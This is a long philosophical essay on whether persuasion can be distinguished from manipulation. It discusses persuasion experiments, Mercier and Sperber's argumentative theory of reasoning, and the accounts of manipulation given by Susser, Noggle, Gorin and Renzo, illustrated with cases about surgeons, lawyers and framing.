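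On balance, the evidence supports the view that argument quality and other features of a message both affect people's opinions. There is weaker evidence about when each matters most. The effects are usually much too small to support Gorgias's claim that a skilled speaker can get people to believe whatever she likes.

### The ubiquity objection and its hidden premise

Small effects are enough for the skeptic, whose argument depends on how common non-rational influence is and not on how powerful it is:

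1. Whenever one person persuades another, some non-rational influence contributes to the change of mind.
2. If any non-rational influence contributes to a change of mind, the persuasion is manipulative.
3. So all persuasion is manipulative.
4. A principled line between manipulative and non-manipulative persuasion needs real cases on both sides.
5. So there is no principled line.

The experiments do not quite establish the first premise. When Chaiken and Maheswaran's participants cared about the task and had clear arguments that conflicted with the source, they followed the arguments alone. A skeptic could reply that the order and wording of the arguments still influenced them. This is plausible, although no experiment could show it for every conversation. But the skeptic could also make the weaker claim that arguments almost never work by reason alone, since a line between persuasion and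 manipulation would be of little use if hardly any real cases fell on one side.

The second premise, which usually goes unstated, is much harder to defend. Suppose the surgeon shuts the door on a noisy corridor before she explains the risks, to make her explanation more persuasive. If distraction keeps people from thinking about arguments, this may well work. If it does, something non-rational has influenced the patient's decision, because quiet is not a reason to have an operation. Yet nobody would say that the surgeon manipulated the patient by shutting the door.

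The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has further examples. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to people may add no new information and still not be manipulative. A parent who asks a child to imagine being insulted is appealing to feeling, as people often do when they invoke the Golden Rule. An applicant who dresses up for an interview hopes to make a good impression, though one smart outfit is little evidence of what she is like from day to day. A skeptic may call all of this manipulation in a morally neutral sense, but then we would want to know what distinguishes objectionable manipulation from the rest, which was the original question.

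The skeptic's second premise does, however, follow from defining manipulation as all influence other than coercion and rational persuasion, if a rational persuader may use *only* reasons. The ubiquity objection succeeds against that definition, at least if cues are non-rational.

A natural repair is to call persuasion manipulative only if it works mainly through non-rational influence, but how much a cue influences someone depends heavily on the listener, whereas an accusation of manipulation is about what the speaker did. In the 1981 experiment, the students heard the same man read the same words, and he made no attempt to suit them to different listeners. If his supposed expertise counts as a non-rational influence, he would have persuaded the students who faced the exam and manipulated those who didn't, simply because the second group had less reason to pay attention.

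### Are the cues reasons?

Relying on someone's expertise can be reasonable, as when a patient takes her surgeon's word about survival rates, but the argument so far has assumed that it is non-rational. Kruglanski and Thompson argue that all persuasion works by a single process, in which people draw conclusions from evidence. On this "unimodel", information about the source and arguments in the message are two kinds of evidence that play the same role. Someone who thinks "experts are usually right, and this speaker is an expert" is reasoning from premises just as much as someone who thinks "exams that raise test scores are worth having, and these exams raise them".

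A cue supports a claim if it is more likely to occur when the claim is true than when it is false. If an expert endorses 80% of good proposals and 40% of bad ones, for example, her endorsement doubles the odds that a proposal is good. A charming speaker's endorsement does not change the odds if he endorses good and bad proposals equally often.

People seem to make some use of this difference when they care about the answer. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe an experiment in which Peter Darke and colleagues told students that 80 percent of their peers supported, or opposed, a plan for comprehensive exams, according to a poll of either 10 students or 1,000. Students who expected to face the exams gave more weight to the larger poll, as they should have. Those who didn't were swayed equally by either poll. Both groups used majority opinion as a cue, but only the first treated it as evidence whose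 strength depended on the size of the poll.

Chaiken does not regard heuristic processing as irrational, because she thinks people can use either process to try to reach an accurate opinion. But she and Ledgerwood add that people sometimes choose their rules to suit the conclusion they want. Someone may trust experts who share her politics and then, when an expert disagrees with her, decide that outsiders can't be trusted. Both judgments have the form of an inference from evidence. So even if the unimodel is right about how persuasion works, it doesn't show that people who follow cues are responding well to their reasons.

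The philosopher Neil Levy makes a related argument about nudges in *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019). He argues that well-designed nudges present reasons to psychological mechanisms whose function is to respond to reasons of that kind. He therefore rejects the view, often shared by critics and defenders of nudging, that nudges bypass our reasoning. For example, when an employer enrols new staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out, an employee who stays in may be treating the default as a recommendation from someone who has thought about pensions more than she has.

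The wording of a survival rate can carry a recommendation too. Experiments by Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie suggest that speakers choose between equivalent descriptions partly according to what they take to be normal, so that a listener can learn something from the choice. A patient who hears "90 percent survive" could reasonably infer that her surgeon considers this a good rate, and her surgeon does. (Whether a surgeon may choose her words for their effect, given that she has to choose some words, is a separate question.)

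This explanation fits the patient better than it fits the physicians in McNeil's study. They were reading a questionnaire, not listening to a colleague, and they had all the figures they needed to judge the treatments themselves. Perhaps they still took the wording as a hint, out of a habit that serves them well in conversation. But even if this habit is a way of responding to reasons, it is not a very good one, because it makes their choices depend so heavily on which of two equivalent tables they see.

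If many cues are reasons, much of the ubiquity objection's first premise fails. Trust in experts, attention to what others think and sensitivity to a speaker's choice of words would no longer count as non-rational influences in every argument. A defender of the line between persuasion and manipulation might then propose that persuaders, unlike manipulators, give reasons.

Many manipulators also give reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. He might convince her that her friends will reject her if she doesn't, or make it clear that he will sulk or end their friendship. If what he tells her is true, he has given her a reason, because losing a friend would be bad for her, and it may be rational for her to give in. Yet people call these tactics peer pressure and emotional blackmail, and usually regard them as manipulative.

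Irving might also gaslight Tonya, making her doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on his. If evidence about who is reliable is a reason like any other, then evidence that Tonya is unreliable is a reason for her to defer to Irving. The defender can object that Irving's evidence is false or misleading, and can say the same of a salesman who wears a white coat to look like a doctor. But this objection doesn't apply to emotional blackmail when the threat is sincere, or to a surgeon who picks the wording that will sway her patient most and would have picked it whether or not she thought the survival rate was good.

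A defender of the line between persuasion and manipulation has to distinguish between kinds of reasons, or between ways of using them, to separate an honest explanation of the risks from Irving's threat to sulk. The difference between reasons and cues does not separate these two cases.

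## The theory that reasoning evolved for persuading others

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think that we evolved the ability to reason mainly to argue with each other, rather than to find out what is true or decide what to do, as most people would say. A skeptic might conclude that giving reasons is just one more way of getting people to agree with us. But the theory only works if listeners are fairly good at telling strong arguments from weak ones, which helps the case for a principled line between persuasion and manipulation.

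### Why listeners want arguments

Mercier and Sperber's paper *Why do humans reason?* (2011), whose ideas they developed in their book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), starts from a problem about communication. Speakers can often gain by misleading listeners. If listeners lost too much by this, they would stop listening, and nobody would have any reason to talk. So listeners need a way to filter what they hear. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Clément and colleagues claim that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for this, which they call epistemic vigilance.

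Two of these mechanisms matter most here. One adjusts our trust in a speaker according to how competent and well-meaning she seems. Three-year-olds already take some account of competence, and children learn to distrust ill-meaning speakers between the ages of three and six. The other mechanism compares what we hear with what we already believe.

Vigilance can also lead people to reject true claims. Suppose a stranger tells you that a mushroom you have always picked is poisonous. You have no reason to trust her, and her claim conflicts with your own experience. She might show you that she is an expert on fungi. If she can't, she can start from things you already accept, such as that two of your neighbours fell ill last night and that these mushrooms were the only food they had shared. You would then find it harder to reject her conclusion than to accept it. According to Mercier and Sperber,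 the main function of reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments like hers.

Mercier and Sperber use "function" to mean the effect that explains why a trait evolved and persisted. A trait can have several functions. We use our feet for both walking and running, but their shape suits walking better, which is evidence that walking is their main function. Mercier and Sperber make the same kind of case for reasoning, claiming that its strengths and weaknesses are those we would expect in a tool for argument.

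### Lazy speakers and demanding listeners

If people reason in order to convince others, they should look mostly for arguments for their own side. They also needn't work very hard on their first attempt, because a listener who isn't convinced will usually explain why. Listeners should be more demanding, since a bad argument could mislead them.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested this by tricking people into judging their own arguments. In their first experiment, 237 people answered five logic problems online and explained their answers. They then saw each problem again with a reminder of their answer, alongside a different answer and explanation supposedly from another participant. For one problem, the reminder showed an answer they hadn't given, and the "other participant's" answer and explanation were really their own.

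Afterwards 53 percent said they had noticed the switch, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Of the others, 56 percent rejected their own argument. They rejected 66 percent of their arguments for wrong answers, but only 41 percent of those for right answers. In a second experiment, with 174 people, the figures were 58, 69 and 43 percent. These participants had also given quick answers at the start and then tried to justify them. This did little to improve their answers, as they abandoned 17 percent of the wrong ones and 13 percent of the right ones.

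The share of right answers also rose, from 41 to 62 percent in the first experiment, but the increase exaggerates how well people judged the arguments. In the false reminder, everyone who had been wrong saw the right answer presented as their own, so they could now be right just by sticking to it. If people had rejected good and bad arguments equally often, the share would still have risen to about 51 percent.

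The gap between 66 and 41 percent is better evidence, though it isn't conclusive. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that the people who spotted the trick had tended to do well on the problems, so some of the rest may not have been paying much attention. Inattention would explain why they didn't recognize their own arguments. It less easily explains why they rejected more of the bad ones, although some may have recognized the right answer when they saw it, without finding any flaw in the argument against it. They also rejected about two in five of the arguments for right answers, which casts doubt on how carefully they were listening.

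### Four cards

Groups provide more evidence that people respond to good arguments. In a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in 1966, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other?

The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would refute the rule. Most people choose the E and the 4, the cards the rule mentions, but nothing on the back of the 4 could refute the rule. Only about one person in ten solves the puzzle alone.

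In 1998, 75 percent of the groups David Moshman and Molly Geil tested solved the puzzle, according to Massolo and Traversi's *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (2025). Mercier and Sperber put the figure at 80 percent. Psychologists call it "truth wins" when a single member who sees the answer convinces the others. If one person in ten can solve the puzzle, this explains only part of the result, because a group of five has about a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including a solver. Unless these groups had unusually many solvers, some must have worked out an answer that none of their members had at the start.

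According to Mercier and Sperber, the transcripts show that most people changed their minds only once they were thoroughly convinced that they had been wrong, which suggests they weren't just deferring to whoever seemed cleverest. Extra motivation doesn't seem to be enough either, since paying people for correct answers generally doesn't improve their reasoning. But wanting to refute the rule does help. In one experiment, the rule was a stereotype about a group. More than half of the participants who belonged to the group and disliked the stereotype chose the right cards, compared with under 20 percent of everyone else.

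Recent results are less favorable to groups. Massolo and Traversi had 115 Argentine psychology students judge whether eight arguments about factual matters were logically valid, first alone and then in groups of four or five. Accuracy rose only from 71 to 78 percent. When just one member had been right beforehand, that member often failed to convince the others. These groups were right only 27 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin. Most of their failures involved an invalid argument with a believable conclusion.

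In a second study the arguments were about abortion. Groups again did better overall, but they adopted the majority's initial opinion more often than that of a lone member who was right. Massolo and Traversi speculate that students may have been arguing about abortion instead of logic. They also warn that 92 percent of the students supported abortion, so there was little disagreement to study.

### Listeners who have taken sides

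People judge arguments worst when they already have an opinion to defend. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies of whether it deters crime. The studies used almost identical methods, but participants thought the study that contradicted their view was much worse. Later research found that people who know a lot about politics are especially prone to this bias, because they can think of more objections.

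Mercier and Sperber say that these people had been asked to evaluate arguments but were really producing their own against an opponent. There is some evidence for this, since people spend longer on arguments whose conclusions they reject, and spend most of the extra time looking for objections. But the reply makes the theory harder to refute, because its defenders can always say that biased listeners were acting as speakers. It also limits the benefit the theory can claim for vigilance. If people judge arguments well only when they have no side to defend, vigilance may not help them recognize a good argument from the other party.

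McKenna's draft paper *Sophistry on Steroids?* draws on Mercier's work to argue that marketing and propaganda usually have little or no effect on people's attitudes, because people look out for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart. McKenna allows that the effects on behaviour are more complicated. He also thinks this vigilance may limit how persuasive AI can become, though that looks less likely now that AI systems have been more persuasive than people in experiments.

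Weak effects don't prove that listeners are vigilant in any useful sense. Someone who ignores every political advertisement is hard to persuade, but she misses the true claims along with the false ones. To show that people filter messages well, we would need evidence that they accept good ones more often than bad ones. Small effects can also matter. A campaign that sways one voter in a hundred changes 100,000 minds in an electorate of ten million, which could decide a close election.

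### Did reasoning evolve for this?

Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that there can hardly be any archaeological evidence of early humans arguing, and that other theories make most of the same predictions. They claim to explain those predictions better. Mascarenhas (2019), in *Review of Mercier and Sperber's The Enigma of Reason*, thinks they are too harsh on earlier theories of reasoning.

Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that people often construct arguments for what they already feel is right, and that reasoning may have evolved primarily for argument. But he thinks that if it did, humans later began using it for reflective thinking and important decisions. Even if most groups could solve Wason's puzzle, their success would also fit the theories Massolo and Traversi describe, on which people learned to argue through culture and learned deductive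 logic from arguing.

How reasoning evolved matters less for manipulation than one might expect. Even if our ancestors reasoned only to win arguments, someone today can use reasoning to check her tax return. And if listeners can tell good arguments from bad, that ability matters however they acquired it.

### Two opposite conclusions

A skeptic about the line between persuasion and manipulation could use the theory like this:

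1. People evolved to give reasons because doing so gets others to accept what they wouldn't take on trust.
2. Speakers choose their reasons for their effect on the listener.
3. So giving reasons is a technique of influence, like flattery or a warm voice.
4. So "rational persuasion" names one technique among others, and nothing makes it different in kind.

Some of the evidence makes the third step look even stronger. In an experiment by Itamar Simonson, people chose between a cheap beer and a better, more expensive one. When he added a third beer that was no better than the second but cost more, more people chose the second. Mercier and Sperber think the third beer made that choice easier to justify. The effect was stronger when people had to explain themselves. A shop that stocked the third beer for this purpose would be exploiting its customers' desire for a reason.

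The fourth step doesn't follow, however. Two techniques can have the same purpose and work in very different ways. Real and forged banknotes are both for buying things, but a forged note works only if the shopkeeper fails to notice what it is. Similarly, flattery tends to stop working when the listener sees what the speaker is doing, while a sound argument can still persuade a listener who examines it closely.

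A defender of the line could draw the opposite conclusion. Listeners who were swayed equally by good and bad arguments would do better to ignore arguments altogether. So arguing can persist only if listeners accept good arguments more often than bad ones. They can't do that unless some arguments are better than others, whether or not anyone accepts them.

Mercier reports in a 2016 review that psychologists have been moving from classical logic to standards for judging the strength of everyday arguments. By these standards, an argument can be better without being logically valid. For example, "this will be the first step to disaster" is a good argument if the first step makes the later ones likely, though people often dismiss it as a fallacy. Experiments suggest that people find such arguments more convincing when they are better grounded.

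I don't see how Mercier and Sperber's theory could imply that no argument is better than any other, because the theory depends on some arguments being better than others.

But it doesn't by itself separate persuasion from manipulation. Someone who sincerely repeats a bad argument isn't manipulating anyone, and Irving's threat to sulk gives Tonya a real reason to change her plans.

### The lawyer who doesn't believe her case

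A lawyer is defending a man accused of burglary, and she thinks he did it. She points out to the jury that the only witness saw the burglar at night from 60 metres away, and the jurors acquit because they agree that this leaves room for doubt.

The skeptic will point out, correctly, that the defense lawyer chose the argument because it would work and would have argued the opposite if the prosecution had hired her. Neither fact gives the jurors a reason to ignore the distance, and the argument is as good as it would be from a lawyer who believed the defendant was innocent. Mitchell and Douglas's definition of rational persuasion does not require sincerity, so she can meet all its conditions while believing he is guilty.

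Her disbelief would matter if she told the jurors that she was certain of his innocence, because she would be asking them to trust her and her apparent conviction would mislead them. The two kinds of vigilance explain the difference. Jurors can assess an argument about distance without knowing what she thinks, but they can't assess her word that way. Arguments don't remove the need for trust entirely, since the jurors may still have to take someone's word that the distance was 60 metres.

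The lawyer's omissions are a harder problem. Suppose the witness had known the defendant for years, which makes a mistake less likely. If the lawyer doesn't mention this in court, the prosecutor will. Mercier and Sperber think one-sided reasoning can divide labour efficiently, with each person finding the arguments for one view and the others testing them. A trial divides the work in much the same way.

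Now suppose the same lawyer is alone with a client who is deciding whether to accept a settlement. The lawyer will earn more if the case goes to trial, so she gives only the arguments for going to trial, all of them sound. The client may evaluate every argument correctly and still decide badly, because nobody else is there to argue for settling, and her ability to tell good arguments from bad doesn't protect her from what the lawyer leaves out.

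## Accounts that permit emotion and framing but still draw a line

A defender of the line between persuasion and manipulation can agree that tone, wording and emotion affect nearly every conversation but deny that this makes them manipulative. She has to say what does make an influence manipulative. It can't simply be a lack of reasons, since the lawyer who wants her client to go to trial manipulates him using only sound arguments. Philosophers have proposed at least four other answers.

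### Hidden influence

In their law review article *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. On this definition, irrational influence isn't manipulation unless it is hidden, and hidden influence is manipulation even when it leads to a rational decision.

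Suppose you love martinis but ought not to drink. Your friends don't want to drink alone, so they parade the finest martinis in front of you until you give in. Susser and colleagues deny that this is manipulation, because you knew what your friends were doing and could weigh the temptation like any other consideration. Other friends, who know that you worry about your weight, secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You read the articles and decide not to drink. Susser and colleagues think these friends have manipulated you, even though you agree that you made the better decision.

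On this account, a speaker may appeal to emotion by pleading, charming or frightening, as long as the listener can see that she is doing it. The account also handles framing well, because a patient who hears "90 percent survive" is unlikely to notice that the choice of verb helped persuade her.

But many innocent influences go unnoticed too. The surgeon who shuts the door on a noisy corridor may never mention that a patient who can concentrate is easier to convince. Susser and colleagues can say this isn't manipulation, because they also think manipulators exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions, and the shut door protects the patient from one. But by that condition, the friends who post the articles don't seem to be manipulating you either, because they don't obviously exploit a weakness. If the articles are accurate, they give you facts about something you care about. If your worry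 about your weight counts as a weakness, so does almost any concern a speaker could appeal to.

Open pressure is a more familiar problem. Noggle points out that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips seem manipulative even when the target knows what is going on. A teenager who asks for a new phone every evening for a month hides neither the nagging nor the intention behind it, so the example also challenges some philosophers' proposal that only the manipulator's intention needs to be covert. Frightening people openly can also seem manipulative. The "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American election showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, while a voiceover insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. People often cite it as an example of manipulation, although Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear.

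Susser and colleagues could treat nagging as they treat the martinis. They argue that if you couldn't resist the martinis, your friends coerced you, and if you could have resisted, you let a bad reason persuade you. This reply is consistent, but it implies that emotional blackmail is also either coercion or persuasion, even though it is one of the things people most readily call manipulation.

Even if manipulation is hidden influence, it isn't obvious why hiding an influence is wrong. Susser and colleagues think hidden influence deprives people of authorship over their decisions. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that someone can fall for manipulation while remaining fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests could show whether manipulative technology makes people less autonomous.

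### Induced mistakes

In a 1996 paper, Noggle argued that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short of those ideals. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the decision, and an emotion should fit the situation. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes this as the most influential account of manipulation.

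One account permits emotional appeals as long as the emotion is appropriate. A surgeon may frighten a patient who is ignoring a serious danger, because the patient ought to be afraid. The surgeon manipulates the patient only if she tries to cause more fear than the danger warrants.

Iago fits this description, since he gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. So does a spouse who makes the other feel guiltier than they should. Nagging doesn't obviously fit, because the parent who finally buys the phone may have no false beliefs about it and no inappropriate emotions. Noggle therefore broadens his account in a 2025 book. On his Mistake Account, manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake, which can be either a faulty mental state or an *akratic* choice, one that goes against the chooser's own judgment about what is best. The parent's choice is akratic because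 they buy the phone to get some peace while still thinking the teenager shouldn't have it.

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, Noggle acknowledges that this explanation of pressure may not convince everyone and cites a critical discussion by the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. Irving's sincere threat to sulk shows the difficulty. Tonya might calmly decide that keeping Irving's friendship is worth changing her plans, and act on that decision. She would then have neither misjudged anything nor acted against her better judgment. Noggle could deny that Irving manipulated her and call his threat a mild form of coercion, but then, like Susser and colleagues, he would have to give up a standard example of manipulation.

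The Mistake Account also may not explain what is wrong with manipulation. If manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad, then a misprinted leaflet that overstates the survival rate is bad in the same way as a surgeon who overstates it on purpose. But people often experience manipulation as a violation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and few would feel violated by a misprint.

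### Failing to track reasons

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), Gorin argues that manipulators need not bypass or subvert their targets' reasoning. He imagines Jones, a candidate for President who regularly quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives, although he is very skeptical that God exists. The quotations would work only on listeners who can reason. Jones counts on voters to infer that he is like them and to treat this as a reason to vote for him. Gorin thinks that if the quotations play a large part in winning their votes, Jones has plausibly manipulated them without bypassing their reasoning.

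One could still say that Jones subverts the voters' reasoning by misleading them about himself, so Gorin describes manipulators who use only good reasons. In one example, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. He gives you sensible advice and sound arguments to gain your trust, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Gorin thinks he was manipulating you all along. Gorin adds to Claudia Mills's remark about manipulators and bad reasons that a manipulator will use a good reason just as readily if it works as well.

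Gorin himself defines manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons", in a later paper quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A thermometer tracks the temperature because its reading would have been different if the temperature had been different. The liar's advice doesn't track your reasons, because he would have given you bad advice if that had been a better way to win your trust.

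Gorin has called his account similar to Noggle's, according to *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. The main difference is that Gorin looks at how the speaker's influence works, while Noggle looks at whether it leads to a mistake. The liar's case doesn't separate the two accounts very well, because you did make a mistake in thinking he was honest.

Another of Gorin's examples is a better test. Green is running for President only because she wants to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she would lose if she centred her campaign on this, so on every other issue she adopts whatever position is most popular and argues for it persuasively. Gorin thinks she acts manipulatively even if the popular positions are all correct and give people good reason to vote for her. Yet a politician who adopts policies because voters want them may simply be representing the voters. Green seems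 to act wrongly because she hides how much she cares about the one issue on which most of her supporters disagree with her, a mistake Noggle could also point to.

The defense lawyer who doubts her client's innocence is a harder case for Gorin. She picks her arguments to win, so her choice doesn't track what the jurors have reason to believe, but she does nothing they could fairly object to. Gorin could answer that the trial as a whole tracks their reasons, because the prosecutor will mention whatever she leaves out. This would also explain why it is worse for her to give one-sided advice to a client in private. But then whether the same argument from the same lawyer is manipulative depends on whether someone else presents the other side.

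### Turning someone's agency against her reasons

Massimo Renzo agrees with Gorin that manipulators can work through people's reasoning, and thinks this is essential to manipulation. In his 2025 account, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to the reasons they have, to make them either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason.

When Iago drops the handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious, Othello draws the conclusion himself. Iago's plan uses Othello's ability to reason, which is why Renzo considers manipulation a special way of using a person as a means. This view explains the sense of violation better than the Mistake Account does.

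Renzo's account also covers manipulation for someone's own good, because it includes cases where someone is led to do the right thing for the wrong reason. Suppose Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving keeps her away by falsely telling her that the partner has moved abroad. She does what she has reason to do, but because of the lie rather than the abuse. On Renzo's view, Irving is still imposing an end on her, even though she shares it.

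Renzo's account has trouble with influences that don't involve the target's agency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a subliminal message that could make people buy a drink without engaging their deliberation would be a clear case of manipulation. Renzo would have to call it something else, such as mind control. This is a minor problem for his account, because such messages almost certainly don't have that much power.

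Sincere threats are a bigger problem. Tonya may respond well to the new reason Irving's threat gives her. Renzo could say that avoiding a sulk is the wrong kind of reason for her to change her plans, but friends often change their plans to spare each other's feelings, and nobody thinks they are making a mistake.

### The crowded subway car

Some defenders of nudges would object that the surgeon can't avoid influencing her patient. She has to describe the risk as a survival rate or a death rate, and either will push the patient in some direction. In their view, it therefore isn't manipulative for her to choose the wording deliberately.

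The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with an analogy. A man is going to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that the passengers can't help bumping into each other. Just as the door is closing, he deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the car to make him late. He can't excuse this by saying that somebody was bound to bump into the rival anyway. Similarly, people can't avoid influencing each other in non-rational ways, but that doesn't make it acceptable to do so on purpose.

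This defeats the argument from inevitability, but it doesn't show that the surgeon has manipulated anyone. The man on the subway could have refrained from shoving his rival, whereas the surgeon has to choose some wording, and if she knows about framing, she can foresee that any wording will have an effect.

A closer analogy would be a man who can leave the car only by squeezing past one of two people, and who picks his rival in the hope of knocking the interview notes out of the rival's hand. He has to bump into someone, but he doesn't have to choose whom for that reason. Likewise, the surgeon can choose her words for clarity, follow her hospital's usual practice, or give both figures so that the patient at least hears the risk described both ways.

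The shove also does obvious harm, whereas the surgeon believes the operation will help. If the man had bumped a stranger clear of the closing door, the stranger would probably have thanked him, having already wanted to avoid being hit. But the patient is still deciding whether she wants the operation, so the surgeon can't use her wishes to justify tipping the decision through a choice of verb.

The same argument is weaker for omissions. A surgeon can't mention every fact about an operation, but she could easily have mentioned the slow recovery. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, uses "rational manipulation" for a more sympathetic kind of omission, in which a speaker has good grounds for her view and leaves out a true fact because she fears it would mislead the listener. For example, a surgeon might not mention a widely reported death during the same kind of operation,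 because she expects the patient to give it too much weight. On the Mistake Account this may not be manipulation, since the surgeon is trying to prevent a mistake. On the hidden-influence account it probably is, because the patient doesn't know the surgeon is withholding anything.

### Four verdicts on the patient's case

Whether the surgeon has manipulated her patient depends on why she speaks as she does and on which account is right. The table compares three versions of the case. In each, the surgeon thinks the operation is best.

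| Account | She says "90 percent survive" to make the risk look smaller than it is | She says it to calm an exaggerated fear | She openly says she will be hurt if the patient refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulation | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Induced mistakes | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation only if the patient agrees against her own better judgment |
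| Failure to track reasons | Manipulation | Manipulation, but perhaps not wrong | Depends on whether the surgeon's feelings count as a reason |
| Co-opted agency | Manipulation | Not manipulation, if the surgeon wants her to decide on the merits | Manipulation only if the surgeon wants her to agree for the wrong reason |

Most of these verdicts are inferences from the definitions, but Gorin has judged two similar cases himself. In one, a 90-year-old woman demands an expensive treatment that her doctor thinks is futile and has no intention of providing. To avoid hurting or alienating her by telling her so, he says that 10 percent of patients don't survive it rather than that 90 percent do. She then "refuses" it. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulated her.

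In the other case, a doctor uses framing to help a severely depressed patient make the choice that fits her own considered judgment. Gorin counts this as manipulation too, but doesn't think it is wrong, because the patient isn't responding well enough to reasons and the doctor is steering her towards something she has good reason to do. A patient who is merely frightened may still be able to respond to reasons, so it is less clear that her surgeon may use framing in this way.

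All four accounts condemn the surgeon who makes the risk look smaller than it is, and none of them has to condemn a surgeon whose warmth is sincere and obvious. This answers the ubiquity objection well, because there are real cases on both sides of the line even if no argument works by reason alone. But the accounts disagree about the other two surgeons, so they can't all be right about where the line is.

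### Whose standard?

Three of the four verdicts against the first surgeon assume that we know how seriously a patient should take a 10 percent risk of death. Suppose the patient would agree to the operation on hearing "90 percent survive" and refuse it on hearing "10 percent die". Unless having the operation and refusing it are equally good choices, one of these decisions would be a mistake. But we can't say that the survival wording caused a mistake until we know which decision was wrong.

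Philosophers disagree about whose standard determines what counts as a mistake. In 1996 Noggle used the influencer's own standard, so a manipulator has to be trying to induce what she regards as a faulty state of mind. If two surgeons sincerely disagree about an operation, and each presents the risk in the way she thinks is accurate, neither is a manipulator. We can therefore apply the definition without deciding which surgeon is right. But it also has the strange consequence that a fanatic who terrifies people with stories about an imaginary enemy doesn't manipulate them if he is terrified too.

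Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, which would count the fanatic as a manipulator. The drawback is that we must decide whether the enemy is imaginary before we can classify the speech, just as we must decide who is right about the operation before we can classify what either surgeon says. Anne Barnhill suggests that people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point, in which case ordinary usage won't settle it.

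Accounts based on reasons face the same choice. Gorin describes a man named Jacques who believes that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, presents him with the strongest arguments against God's existence. They convince Jacques, and he kills himself. Jacques had reason to do this given his other beliefs, but not by a more objective standard, because he was wrong to think that a life without God isn't worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several more notions of reason, including moral and prudential ones, and says these accounts are difficult to evaluate until their defenders specify which they mean.

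The hidden-influence account still needs a standard for thinking well. We can find out whether a patient noticed an influence without deciding whether it gave her a good reason. But Susser and colleagues also need to distinguish exploiting a patient's weaknesses from shutting a door to help her think, and we can't identify weaknesses in someone's thinking without such a standard.

A skeptic can ask where these standards come from. If people accept a standard only because someone persuaded them to, a defender who calls the patient's decision a mistake is just trying to persuade us of something else.

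## Whether truth can be told apart from successful persuasion

The skeptic's question about where our standards come from leads to a general argument against a principled line between persuasion and manipulation:

1. To tell manipulation from other persuasion, we have to know what is true or which reasons are good.
2. We come to accept a truth, or a standard for good reasons, only through persuasion.
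3. So there is no truth or good reason apart from what persuasion has led people to accept.
4. So someone who calls an influence manipulative is only reporting that a different persuader won her over.

The second step uses the word "persuasion" too broadly, since nobody has to persuade you that it's raining when you are standing in the rain. Even if we grant the second step, the third doesn't follow. You have to weigh a suitcase to find out how heavy it is, but weighing it doesn't make it heavy. Some writers have further reasons for the third step, while others don't accept it but still doubt that we can judge persuasion by any neutral standard.

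### The invented patients

Science is a good test for these views because scientists both argue and observe. *Rhetoric of Science* points out that discourse is part of "creating, or, if one prefers, arriving at" scientific knowledge from the beginning. Much of the dispute is about whether scientists create knowledge or arrive at it.

Suppose heart specialists argue for ten years about whether patients should take a certain drug before an operation. An investigator publishes a trial reporting that 50 of 1,000 patients died without the drug and 30 of 1,000 with it. Critics question his methods, he answers them, and soon nearly every specialist recommends the drug. But he invented the patients, and the drug does not affect how many people die. When the specialists agreed that the drug saved lives, was that true? Did the investigator manipulate them?

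### Truth as something people make

The rhetoric scholar Robert Scott started much of this debate with his 1967 essay "On Viewing Rhetoric as Epistemic" ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). According to RhetorClick's wiki entry *Scott, Robert L. "On Viewing Rhetoric as Epistemic"*, he argues against the absolute truth that classical writers such as Plato believed in. He draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of analytic arguments, such as syllogisms, which are supposed to hold at all times. Scott argues that these can't supply facts about the world, because such facts depend on time and circumstance. People have to settle them through "cooperative critical inquiry", as in a good debate. Behr's *Communicating Christ to the Postmodern World* quotes Scott's conclusion that truth is "something to be created moment by moment".

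Toulmin's point shows that logic alone can't tell us whether the drug works, but not that debate makes it work, because people can also observe the drug's effects. Scott's view is more plausible for matters that depend on us. When a committee agrees to meet on Tuesdays, the agreement makes it true that the committee meets on Tuesdays. Some social and ethical truths may be like this, and Scott later described the knowledge that rhetoric aims at as "social and ethical".

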